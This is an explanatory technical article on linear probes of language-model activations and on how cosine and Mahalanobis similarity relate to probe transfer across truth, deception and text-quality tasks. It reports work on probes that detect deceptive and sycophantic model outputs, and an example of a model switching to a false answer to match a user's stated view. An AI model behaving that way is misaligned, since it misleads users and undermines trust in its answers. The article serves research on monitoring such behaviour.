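# Do linear probes find general features of belief or judgement? What probe similarity across tasks shows

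## What a probe reads, and what a general feature of judgement would be

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states. They use it to try to learn what information the model has computed at some point in its processing, such as whether a sentence in its input is true or which of two summaries is better. The trained probe amounts to a direction in the space of those internal states. If the probes for true sentences and better summaries pointed the same way, that would suggest one reusable representation of something like soundness. A single probe could then monitor a model across many tasks, including tasks for which nobody has labels. Researchers disagree about how far models work like this, partly because they compare probes for quite different things.

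### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computing steps called layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain what a layer does. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then processes each token's numbers separately. The model uses the last token's numbers at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability.

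Each layer computes a change to the list of numbers it receives and adds it to that list, so *x* becomes *x* + *r*(*x*). The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B as its main model, in which an activation has 8,192 numbers and is therefore a point in 8,192-dimensional space. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation over "Paris" in "Paris is in France" cannot depend on the word "France". Researchers who want a signal about a whole sentence therefore read the activation over its last word or full stop, or average over several tokens.

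### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed the method on networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. In their account, a probe tests whether information about a given factor is present in a particular part of the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as inspired by neuroscience, where researchers look for the same kind of information in patterns of brain activity. Researchers studying an artificial network have the advantage of perfect access to every neuron's activation.

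If an activation had only two numbers, a model might produce (3, 1) at the end of the true sentence "Paris is in France" and (1, 2) at the end of the false sentence "Paris is in Japan". A probe with the weights (2, −1) would score the true sentence at 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and the false one at 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. Subtracting a threshold of 2.5 gives 2.5 and −2.5, and a positive result means "true". The logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, turns these results into probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08.

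Real probes have thousands of weights, which researchers fit to hundreds or thousands of labelled sentences. They then test the probe on sentences left out of training, because a probe with so many weights can fit even random labels on its training data. Accuracy is the share of test sentences that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false sentences higher. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change the ranking, so only the direction of the weight vector matters for AUROC. Researchers test transfer by applying the same direction, without refitting it, to activations from another task.

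*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the usual reason for using a linear probe even though a larger classifier might score better: a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use. Alain and Bengio make a related point by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone standing near the lion. Similarly, a network cannot add information about its input from one layer to the next. It can only rearrange that information into a form that is easier to use, and a linear probe measures how easy to use it has become.

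### Four ways to find a direction

Logistic regression is the most common method for building a supervised probe, one that uses labelled examples. It adjusts the weights until the probe gives high probabilities to the true sentences and low ones to the false. Difference of means is cruder and needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from the average activation of the true ones. For the toy pair above, this gives (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), the weights used there.

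Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions on realistic data, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains. Suppose that truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while the topic of the sentence moves it along (1, 1) by widely varying amounts. If topics are balanced between true and false sentences, the difference of means recovers (1, 0). Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), perpendicular to the topic direction, because along any other direction the topic would affect the score. The two probes are about 45 degrees apart, even though they come from the same sentences and the same truth feature. The angle between probes for different tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless both were trained with the same method.

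Linear discriminant analysis links the two. It starts from the difference of means and corrects it by the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the coordinates vary together among sentences of the same class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two class averages. The correction turns the probe away from directions in which sentences vary a lot regardless of their truth. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the corrected direction is the same as the one from logistic regression. They apply the correction only when the test data resemble the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference of means.

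The remaining method needs no labels. It uses contrast pairs, which are two prompts that are identical except for opposite verdicts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced them. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that appends "This statement is true" to one copy of "The capital of France is Paris" and "This statement is false" to the other. The experimenter records the activation over the final word of each prompt, then subtracts one from the other to cancel whatever the prompts share, such as France, Paris and the grammar of the sentence.

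The subtraction leaves two differences. One prompt ends in "true" and the other in "false", and one verdict is right while the other is wrong. To remove the difference in wording, the experimenter first centres the data by subtracting the average "true" activation from each "true" activation, and likewise for "false". The remaining difference should point one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones. The first principal component, which is the axis along which the differences vary most, should find this direction. The experimenter then labels each statement by which side of zero it falls on along that axis.

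This unsupervised probe assumes that, once differences in wording are removed, the most prominent remaining difference is the knowledge the experimenter is looking for. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this assumption explicit. The procedure does not guarantee that the assumption holds or determine which end of the axis means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one. Their main method, contrast-consistent search, uses the same pairs but looks for a direction along which the probabilities of the two prompts add up to one, with one of them close to zero.

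Contrast pairs also suit supervised probes, since logistic regression can run on the centred differences, and they can be used for matters of taste. To compare two summaries, Maiya and colleagues end one version of the prompt with the claim that Choice 1 is more coherent, and the other with the claim that Choice 2 is. A probe on these pairs reads whether a stated verdict fits, whereas a probe on the bare sentence "Paris is in France" reads something about a sentence that contains no verdict. It is an open question whether a model handles the two in the same way.

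### What the direction might stand for

Published work describes probes as detecting truth, knowledge, belief, honesty or preference, sometimes with little notice that these come apart. Maiya and colleagues put "belief" and "judgement" in quotation marks when they describe the features they are after. At least five properties need separate names:

- **Truth of a statement.** "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, whoever writes it and for whatever purpose.
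- **Correctness.** The model's own answer to a question is right or wrong. Marks and Tegmark leave this out of their definition of truth, on the ground that a question followed by "France" is not a statement.
- **Assent.** The model agrees with a claim, which may be true or false.
- **Honesty.** What the model says matches what it would otherwise give as its answer.
- **Quality.** One text is more coherent or more engaging than another, usually according to human raters.

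If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model that never learned the fact may answer "Sydney", which is incorrect but not dishonest. Another model answers "Canberra" when asked plainly, but switches to "Sydney" when the user claims to be a geographer and favours Sydney. The second model is agreeing with a falsehood, and it is also lying by the test of Ying and colleagues, who check whether a model changes its answer to match the user's. If the user had favoured Canberra, the same readiness to agree would have produced a true statement. Any of these replies could also be well or badly written.

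A dataset rarely separates all of these. Training labels have to come from settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that settled facts also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed, so a probe could score just as well by tracking either property. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

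The hypothesis under test is that a single direction nevertheless serves many of these tasks. Burns and colleagues suggested an early version, that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of what is true. The simplest alternative is that a model keeps separate directions for separate tasks, so a probe for facts about cities would be useless on arithmetic, let alone on the quality of summaries. Ying and colleagues propose a third possibility, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, in which a model contains directions of every degree of generality. Some work across all domains, some across a few, and some in only one. They state the hypothesis for truthfulness and suggest that it may hold for other concepts. Extending either this hypothesis or the single-direction one to text quality needs separate evidence.

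If directions of different generality coexist, it is hard to interpret how well a probe transfers to a new task. A probe trained on one task will pick up whatever mixture of general and task-specific signals separates its training examples. On a new task, the task-specific part may act as noise and outweigh the general part, so that transfer fails even though a general direction exists. Ying and colleagues make this argument against earlier work that took failed transfer as proof of separate representations. They add that good transfer does not rule out task-specific directions.

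Marks and Tegmark describe a worse case. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and such association correlates with truth in sentences like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China". A probe that had learned association would score false negated sentences above true ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5, even if the activations also held some other truth signal.

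### Decodable, shared, used

Claims about probes come in three strengths. The weakest is that a judgement is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The evidence for this is a score above chance on new examples from a dataset in which superficial cues, such as word choice, do not predict the label. A poor score is harder to interpret. Burns and colleagues note that their method requires a model that can evaluate the statement and does so while processing it, and either condition may fail.

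A stronger claim is that two tasks *share* the decoded signal. Evidence for this can come from probes that transfer without refitting, or from a similarity between probe directions that accounts for how the activations vary. Another method is erasure, in which the experimenter removes the linear information about one task's labels and checks whether the other task's labels can still be decoded. All three results could also come from a shared signal unrelated to judgement. For example, if true statements and good summaries both consist of likelier text, a probe for likelihood would transfer between them. Only examples in which likely text is false or badly written can test for this.

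The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the signal in producing its output. Alain and Bengio designed probes not to affect the model, so no probe score can establish use. An experimenter has to intervene, by steering (adding the direction to the activations while the model runs) or by ablation (projecting the direction out), and see whether the output changes as predicted. Philosophers also distinguish between carrying information and using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding, who requires both that a pattern of activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information for its task. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by the information alone and treat causal importance as a separate question, so a direction can be fully general in their sense without affecting what the model writes.

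Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than Harding does, because they want to know when a representation deserves the name of belief. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The decoded verdicts should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The verdicts should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
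- **Uniformity.** The same representation, read in the same way, should serve across subject matters.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way that an agent relies on a belief, when it computes its output.

Cross-task similarity is mainly evidence about uniformity. It also bears on coherence when the two "tasks" are a set of statements and their negations. It presupposes a fair degree of accuracy and does not establish use. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track the truth with a different code for each subject and in some sense still have beliefs, but a probe trained on some subjects could not then be used to read its judgements on a new one. They count a model as having two codes even if it stores truth values along a single axis but reverses the direction from one subject to another. By this standard, an AUROC of 0.1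 on a new task is a failure of uniformity, although it shows that the probe has found an informative axis there.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, test for coherence by probing across datasets, for uniformity by training probes on diverse data, and for use by steering. Their uniformity test is arguably more lenient than Herrmann and Levinstein's definition, which requires a representation that extends to domains outside the training set. A joint probe trained on pooled data from several domains can do well on all of them by adding up a separate direction for each, even if the domains share no representation.

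Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for mapping internal directions to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should rest on behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had looked inside the model because behaviour seemed to them an insufficient basis, since people reveal beliefs by betting money on them but a language model has no use for money. Yet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use also depends on behaviour, because we can tell whether a model relies on a direction only from what the model then does.

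## What the similarity of two probes measures

Researchers often compare the directions of two probes by computing the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This can mislead readers about how similarly the probes score examples, because two probes can rank examples almost identically at a wide angle or give unrelated scores when nearly parallel.

### Angles in thousands of dimensions

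For probes with weight vectors *u* and *v*, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator of the cosine multiplies the two probes' corresponding weights and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Probes that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, perpendicular (or orthogonal) ones 0, and opposite ones −1.

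The cosine of two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. For the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, that is 0.011, so nearly all random pairs have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of 0.5 or more (an angle of 60 degrees or less) a third of the time, but in Llama's activations 0.5 is about 45 standard deviations from zero. Calling two probes orthogonal because their cosine is below 0.5 would therefore be a mistake. Even a cosine of 0.1, which looks close to zero on a colour scale from 0 to 1, is nine standard deviations away.

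Random directions are a lenient baseline, though. Suppose all probes in a model put most of their weight on the same hundred axes, perhaps because the activations vary little along the others. The cosine between unrelated probes would then have a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. A stricter baseline is the cosine between a truth probe and probes for something unrelated, such as sentence topic, trained at the same layer of the same model.

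Also, two probes can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. If probe A has a cosine of 0.7 with probe B, and B has a cosine of 0.7 with C, then A and C can still be perpendicular, because the two angles of about 45 degrees can add up to 90. So a probe that resembles the probes for several tasks is weak evidence that those tasks resemble each other.

### Weighting by the data

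Plain cosine similarity counts every coordinate equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their covariance matrix Σ then has the variances 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Two probes can have a strongly negative cosine and still give positively correlated scores. For example, probes with the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. On the activation (10, 1) they give scores of 13 and 7, and on (−10, 1) they give −7 and −13. Across the whole dataset, their scores have a correlation of 0.83. This is because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate, which varies much more than the second and has the same weight in both probes.

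The weights (1, 10) and (−1, 10) show the reverse. Their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Increasing the first coordinate by one standard deviation raises the first probe's score by 10 and lowers the second's by 10. Increasing the second coordinate by one standard deviation raises both scores by 10. The two coordinates' contributions to the covariance cancel, so the correlation between the scores is zero.

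Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes the variation into account by putting the covariance matrix into the formula:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_{\Sigma}(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

A probe's score on an activation *x* is *u*ᵀ*x*, so *u*ᵀΣ*v* is the covariance of the two probes' scores over the dataset. Each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between the scores. For the first pair of probes above, it is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. If all coordinates were uncorrelated and had the same variance, it would equal the plain cosine.

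*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) applies this measure to classifiers that separate photographs from AI-generated images. They use the activations of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space of 768 dimensions. One group of classifiers was trained on images from recent diffusion models and the other on images from ProGAN, an older image generator. The plain cosine between the groups was −0.06, within two standard deviations of what random directions would give. The covariance-weighted cosine was −0.21, which indicates a mild tendency to disagree about which images are synthetic.

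They computed the covariance on the diffusion-model images, and a different dataset could have given a different similarity. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a score correlation of 0.83 on the data above but −0.8 on data that vary equally along both coordinates. A Mahalanobis similarity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the two probes. For assessing whether a probe transfers to a new task, the natural choice is the covariance of the new task's activations. The similarity for transfer from task A to task B can then differ from the similarity for B to A. Transfer itself can also be asymmetric, which plain cosine cannot reflect because it gives one number for both directions.

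### From similarity to transfer

Probes that give correlated scores on a task should do similarly well at it. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out how close this connection is. They were explaining the nearly linear relationship between Mahalanobis similarity and AUROC that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had reported for one model, in which similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98).

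Their derivation concerns two probes. One is the candidate, trained on some other task, whose transfer is in question. The other is the reference, trained on the target task itself. Assume that the target task has equally many true and false examples. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ_pool the average covariance within a class. The candidate *w* has a signal-to-noise ratio of

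$$s=\frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}\,w}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the average scores of true and false examples, and the denominator is the spread of scores within a class. A probe with *s* = 0 cannot separate the classes, and a negative *s* means false examples score higher on average.

Now draw one true and one false example at random and subtract the second score from the first. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, so does this difference. In units of the within-class spread, it has an average of *s* and a standard deviation of √2, because the noise of two examples adds up. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

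$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *x*.

The similarity also depends on *s*. Take as reference the linear discriminant Σ_pool⁻¹δ, which has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any linear probe, and call that highest value *z*. The covariance of the whole dataset is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

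$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}=\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

Putting this covariance and the two probes into the formula for Mahalanobis similarity gives

$$\mathrm{MCS}=\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^{2}/4}{1+s^{2}/4}}$$

If the reference separates the classes very well, *z* is large and drops out of the formula, which becomes

$$\mathrm{MCS}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^{2}}}$$

AUROC and similarity are both S-shaped functions of *s*. They are steepest around zero and flatten at nearly the same rate as *s* grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line.

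| Signal-to-noise ratio *s* | AUROC | Similarity to reference | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The slope of 0.564 is 1/√π, the slope of the curve at *s* = 0. The curve steepens slightly up to *s* = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, where its slope is 0.629, and then flattens. It has to flatten because the straight line would reach an impossible AUROC of 1.06 at a similarity of 1. The relation also covers inverted rankings, with an AUROC of 0.1 corresponding to a similarity of about −0.67.

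Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested the prediction on 24 datasets: ten about truthfulness and lying, six about guessing a person's gender from text, and eight standard language tasks such as classifying reviews by sentiment. They split each target dataset in half, using one half to fit the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other to measure the candidate's AUROC. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit for each similarity measure.

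| Model and datasets | Mahalanobis | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, standard language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

These results are for a single middle layer of each model. At three other layers of the largest model, the R² of the Mahalanobis measure on the truthfulness data was between 0.963 and 0.990. On the standard language tasks, plain cosine barely predicted which probes would transfer, so a low plain cosine is poor evidence that two tasks have separate representations.

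The relation requires the full covariance matrix, including the correlations between coordinates. Using only each coordinate's variance reduced R² on the standard language tasks from 0.936 to 0.002. The relation does not seem to require the score distributions to be exact bell curves. Most were close, with the sycophantic-lying data as the main exception, and in simulations the linear relation held even when the distributions were clearly not bell-shaped.

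The theory also predicts when the linear relationship should fail, and two of these failures appeared in the real activations. When the similarity is computed with the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance, it equals exactly *s*/*z*. It then no longer flattens for large *s*, so it doesn't cancel the bend in AUROC, and R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83. With a difference-of-means probe as the reference, R² fell to 0.79, because such a probe can be far from the linear discriminant that the derivation assumes. The law therefore holds only roughly for the many studies of truth directions that use difference of means.

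Simulations showed the effect of the other two conditions. If even the best linear probe separates the classes poorly, *z* stays in the formula and each task has its own slope. In simulated tasks with *z* between 0.1 and 2, the points for each task lay close to their own line, but a single line fitted to all the tasks had an R² of 0.67. Unequal classes also change the slope. When the share of positive examples ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, a single line had an R² of 0.84. Class imbalance would matter for a lie detector in real use, where lies may be rare.

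### A law that restates transfer

The R² of 0.98 is closer to an identity between two ways of measuring the same thing than to an explanation of why some probes generalise. The reference probe and the estimate of how well the classes separate both come from labelled examples of the target task, and anyone with those labels could test the candidate probe on them directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte list this as a limitation and suggest that unsupervised probes such as contrast-consistent search might one day supply the reference.

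When *z* is very large, the reference gives nearly the same high score to all true examples and nearly the same low score to all false ones, so its scores are almost a copy of the labels. The limiting formula, *s*/√(4 + *s*²), is exactly the correlation between the candidate's scores and 0/1 labels when the two classes are equal in size. The comparison is therefore circular, because similarity to the reference measures only how well the candidate's scores correlate with the right answers.

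In the experiments, *z* was above 20 for every dataset and averaged more than 100 under every set of conditions. Overfitting probably explains part of these high values. The dataset of role-played lies has 371 examples, so the fitting half contains fewer than 200, and a probe with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labelling of so few points. Whatever the cause, the reference's scores on the fitting half must have been close to the labels. The test therefore largely amounts to predicting a candidate's performance on one half of a dataset from its performance on the other.

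The law held for gender and sentiment as well as for lies. It follows from the statistics of linear classifiers, whatever the labels mean, so it is not evidence for a general truth direction over rival hypotheses. The evidence on that question comes from the similarities themselves, particularly which pairs of tasks have high ones.

The measure is still useful because it helps researchers choose which geometry to look at and avoid concluding from a wide angle between two probes that they share nothing. Researchers can also compute the correlation between two probes' scores on unlabelled text, such as ordinary conversations. This shows whether the scores of a probe for false statements and a probe for bad summaries rise and fall together on such text, which can't be determined from each probe's accuracy on its own task.

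### Weights and the direction along which classes differ

Another problem with plain cosine is that it compares probe weights, which describe how to read a signal from the activations, not how the signal appears in them. Haufe and colleagues raised this problem in 2014, and researchers who decode brain recordings now routinely correct for it. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, attribute the difficulty of interpreting such weights to correlated measurements, weak signals and high dimensionality. Language model activations are also correlated and high-dimensional.

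The brain-imaging paper *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simple example in which one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement is that noise alone. Adding the two recovers the quantity exactly, so the best weights are (1, 1). Someone reading the weights would conclude that both measurements matter equally, although the second contains no information about the quantity and only cancels the noise in the first.

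The correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$a=\Sigma w$$

The result is called an activation pattern, and each of its entries is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, the pattern points along (1, 0) because the second measurement does not vary with the recovered quantity. The cosine between the weights and the pattern is 0.71. If the second measurement contained the same noise at a third of the strength, the best weights would be (1, 3) and the cosine would drop to 0.32, even though the first measurement would still relate to the quantity in the same way.

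A linear discriminant has weights Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), so multiplying them by Σ gives its pattern, which is the difference between the class means. Difference of means therefore estimates the direction along which the classes differ, while logistic regression estimates the direction that best separates them.

This also helps to explain why Mahalanobis similarity tracks transfer and plain cosine does not. The numerator of Mahalanobis similarity, *u*ᵀΣ*v*, is the product of one probe's weights with the other probe's *pattern*. A candidate probe transfers if it reads along a direction in which the target classes differ. Plain cosine compares the two probes' weights, which depend partly on the noise each probe learned to cancel in its training data. That noise may differ even between tasks that share a signal.

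Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how large the discrepancy is in language models. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks, and recorded the activation at every token. They then copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Their probes predict this label, which describes an activation's effect on the model's answer, not the truth of a statement.

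Training one probe per task on 25 tasks, at three layers in each of two models, gave 150 probes. In each model, the median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99, as expected from the theory. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The angle between a logistic-regression probe's weights and the difference of means *for the same task* was therefore typically more than 70 degrees.

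The weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two versions' weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. It was 0.99 for both the patterns and the differences of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so versions trained on separate questions would probably have differed more.

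Such results are a reason to compare patterns or scores across tasks instead of weights. But patterns also have a weakness, because a difference of class means includes everything that differs between the classes on average. If true statements are longer than false ones in both datasets, length will appear in both patterns. Logistic regression may also use length, but it can give length little or no weight if another signal separates the classes better.

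### Choices that change a probe's direction

Some of the difference between two probes comes from how researchers train them, and the choice of estimator alone can produce a large gap. In Marks and Tegmark's example of truth and topic, the difference-of-means and logistic regression probes are 45 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.71. But if topic varies ten times as much as truth, the correlation between the two probes' scores is only about 0.10, because the difference-of-means score mostly reflects topic. In this case, plain cosine overstates how much the probes agree.

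Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared estimators on real activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find a deception direction, they told the model to be either honest or deceptive, then had it process the same unfinished factual sentence each time. Difference of means and logistic regression, each averaged over the sentence's tokens, both had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of this kind. On role-played lies, where honest and deceptive characters give different answers to the same question, their AUROCs were 0.654 and 0.706 respectively. Two probes can therefore both separate the classes perfectly on familiar data and still differ on unfamiliar data, because the familiar data do not determine a unique direction.

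The choice of token made a larger difference there. A logistic-regression probe on the last token scored 0.996 on familiar examples but 0.554 on the role-played lies. For sycophancy, where an assistant repeats a user's false belief, the last token worked better than the average over tokens. Difference-of-means probes had an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar arithmetic examples with the last token and 0.802 with the average. The replies in that dataset follow a template and differ mainly in their final words, so averaging weakens the signal.

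Bajwa and Poesio also computed plain cosines between their probes for the same behaviour, and took values well below 1 to mean "genuinely different directions". The directions do differ geometrically, but this doesn't show that the probes pick up different information, because probes at a wide angle can still have closely correlated scores.

Regularisation also affects a probe's direction. Logistic regression in high dimensions normally includes a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are balanced, the probe points along the difference between the class means. As the penalty weakens, the probe turns away from that direction to cancel noise. Mehrafarin and Konstas used cross-validation to choose one of eight penalty strengths for each training run. This suits prediction, but two tasks' probes may differ partly because their penalty strengths differ. Bajwa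 and Poesio used a single strength throughout.

Both pairs of researchers also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before training, which changes the cosine too. In these standardised units, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) from the first example become (10, 3) and (10, −3), and their cosine rises from −0.8 to 0.83. That equals the score correlation only because the two coordinates in the example are uncorrelated, while the coordinates of real activations are generally correlated.

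Sample size limits how similar two probes can be expected to be. When a dataset is small, many directions separate the classes equally well, and which one a probe learns is partly chance. The same is true when a task is very easy. Willi and colleagues warn that the exact direction of their ProGAN classifiers is only weakly determined, since real and synthetic images in that dataset are almost perfectly separable. If two probes for the *same* task, trained on separate samples, have a cosine of 0.5, then probes for two different tasks with exactly the same underlying direction cannot be expected to exceed about 0.5. Without this within-task figure, a moderate cosine between tasks cannot be interpreted, because the tasks may share a direction only in part, or share it fully but have poorly estimated probes.

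Score correlations are less affected by this because directions in which the data do not vary do not change them. Willi and colleagues retrained their diffusion-image detector from five random starting points and found an average covariance-weighted cosine of 0.989 between the resulting versions. All five used the same training images, so the figure does not include the effect of drawing a new sample.

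The same direction may represent different things at different layers, so cosines between probes are hard to interpret unless both probes come from the same layer. But the best layer may differ between tasks. Bajwa and Poesio found that deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 of 32, sycophancy at layer 19 and high-stakes situations at layer 20. Comparing probes for deception and high-stakes situations at a single layer therefore means using a suboptimal probe for at least one of them. Repeating the comparison at several layers shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

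Finally, the sign of the cosine can be arbitrary. A supervised probe points towards whichever class the experimenter labelled as positive, so reversing one probe's labels reverses the sign. An unsupervised axis has no fixed sign. Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring signs. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, reports only the magnitudes of its activation patterns, on the grounds that their signs can depend on arbitrary factors such as class labels and regularisation.

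For truth probes, dropping the sign of the similarity would hide an important failure, in which a probe mostly ranks false statements above true ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on negated statements has a similarity of about −0.67 to the correct reference, and the absolute value would look like a fairly good match. Bajwa and Poesio instead used the labels to point all their directions towards the behaviour in question, so an inverted ranking remains visible. Flipping signs until the cosines are positive would make the probes appear to agree whether or not they did.

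### Confounds and use

Even a well-measured similarity does not show what two probes have in common. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks whether a statement is true, the second tracks how likely its wording is, and the true statements in the test data also have the likelier wording. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular and measure different properties. But if each separates the classes with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, and their noise is independent, their scores have a correlation of 0.5. At a ratio of 4, the correlation is 0.8. The scores correlate only because both are high for true statements and low for false ones.

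Computing the correlation separately for true and for false statements would reveal this, because it would be zero within each group. Willi and colleagues similarly calculate correlations within each class between their detector's scores and visual cues, such as clean framing or the texture of instant film, so that the gap between the classes cannot create them. But two probes that both respond to likely wording would also correlate within each class, and their plain and Mahalanobis similarities could both be close to 1. The two weight vectors and the covariance are not enough to distinguish this case from a shared representation of truth.

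Like a single probe's score, the similarity of two probes cannot show that the model uses the shared signal. Both measures would be unchanged if every later layer ignored the direction.

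## Probes for comparing the quality of texts

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters, for example to choose the better of two summaries. The verdicts of such an "LLM judge" can depend on irrelevant details, such as which summary comes first. In March 2025, Maiya and colleagues tried to get better judgements by training probes on the judge's activations. Their tasks ranged from rating news summaries to putting the events of a story in order. Probes for one kind of comparison often worked on another, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes track "general features of belief or judgement".

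### The pairwise prompt

The prompt contains two texts, numbered 1 and 2, and a question about which is better in some respect, for example which is more coherent. It ends with the start of an answer, "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice". Each contrast pair consists of two copies of this prompt, one completed with "1" and the other with "2". Maiya and colleagues record the activation at this last digit, after the model's final layer.

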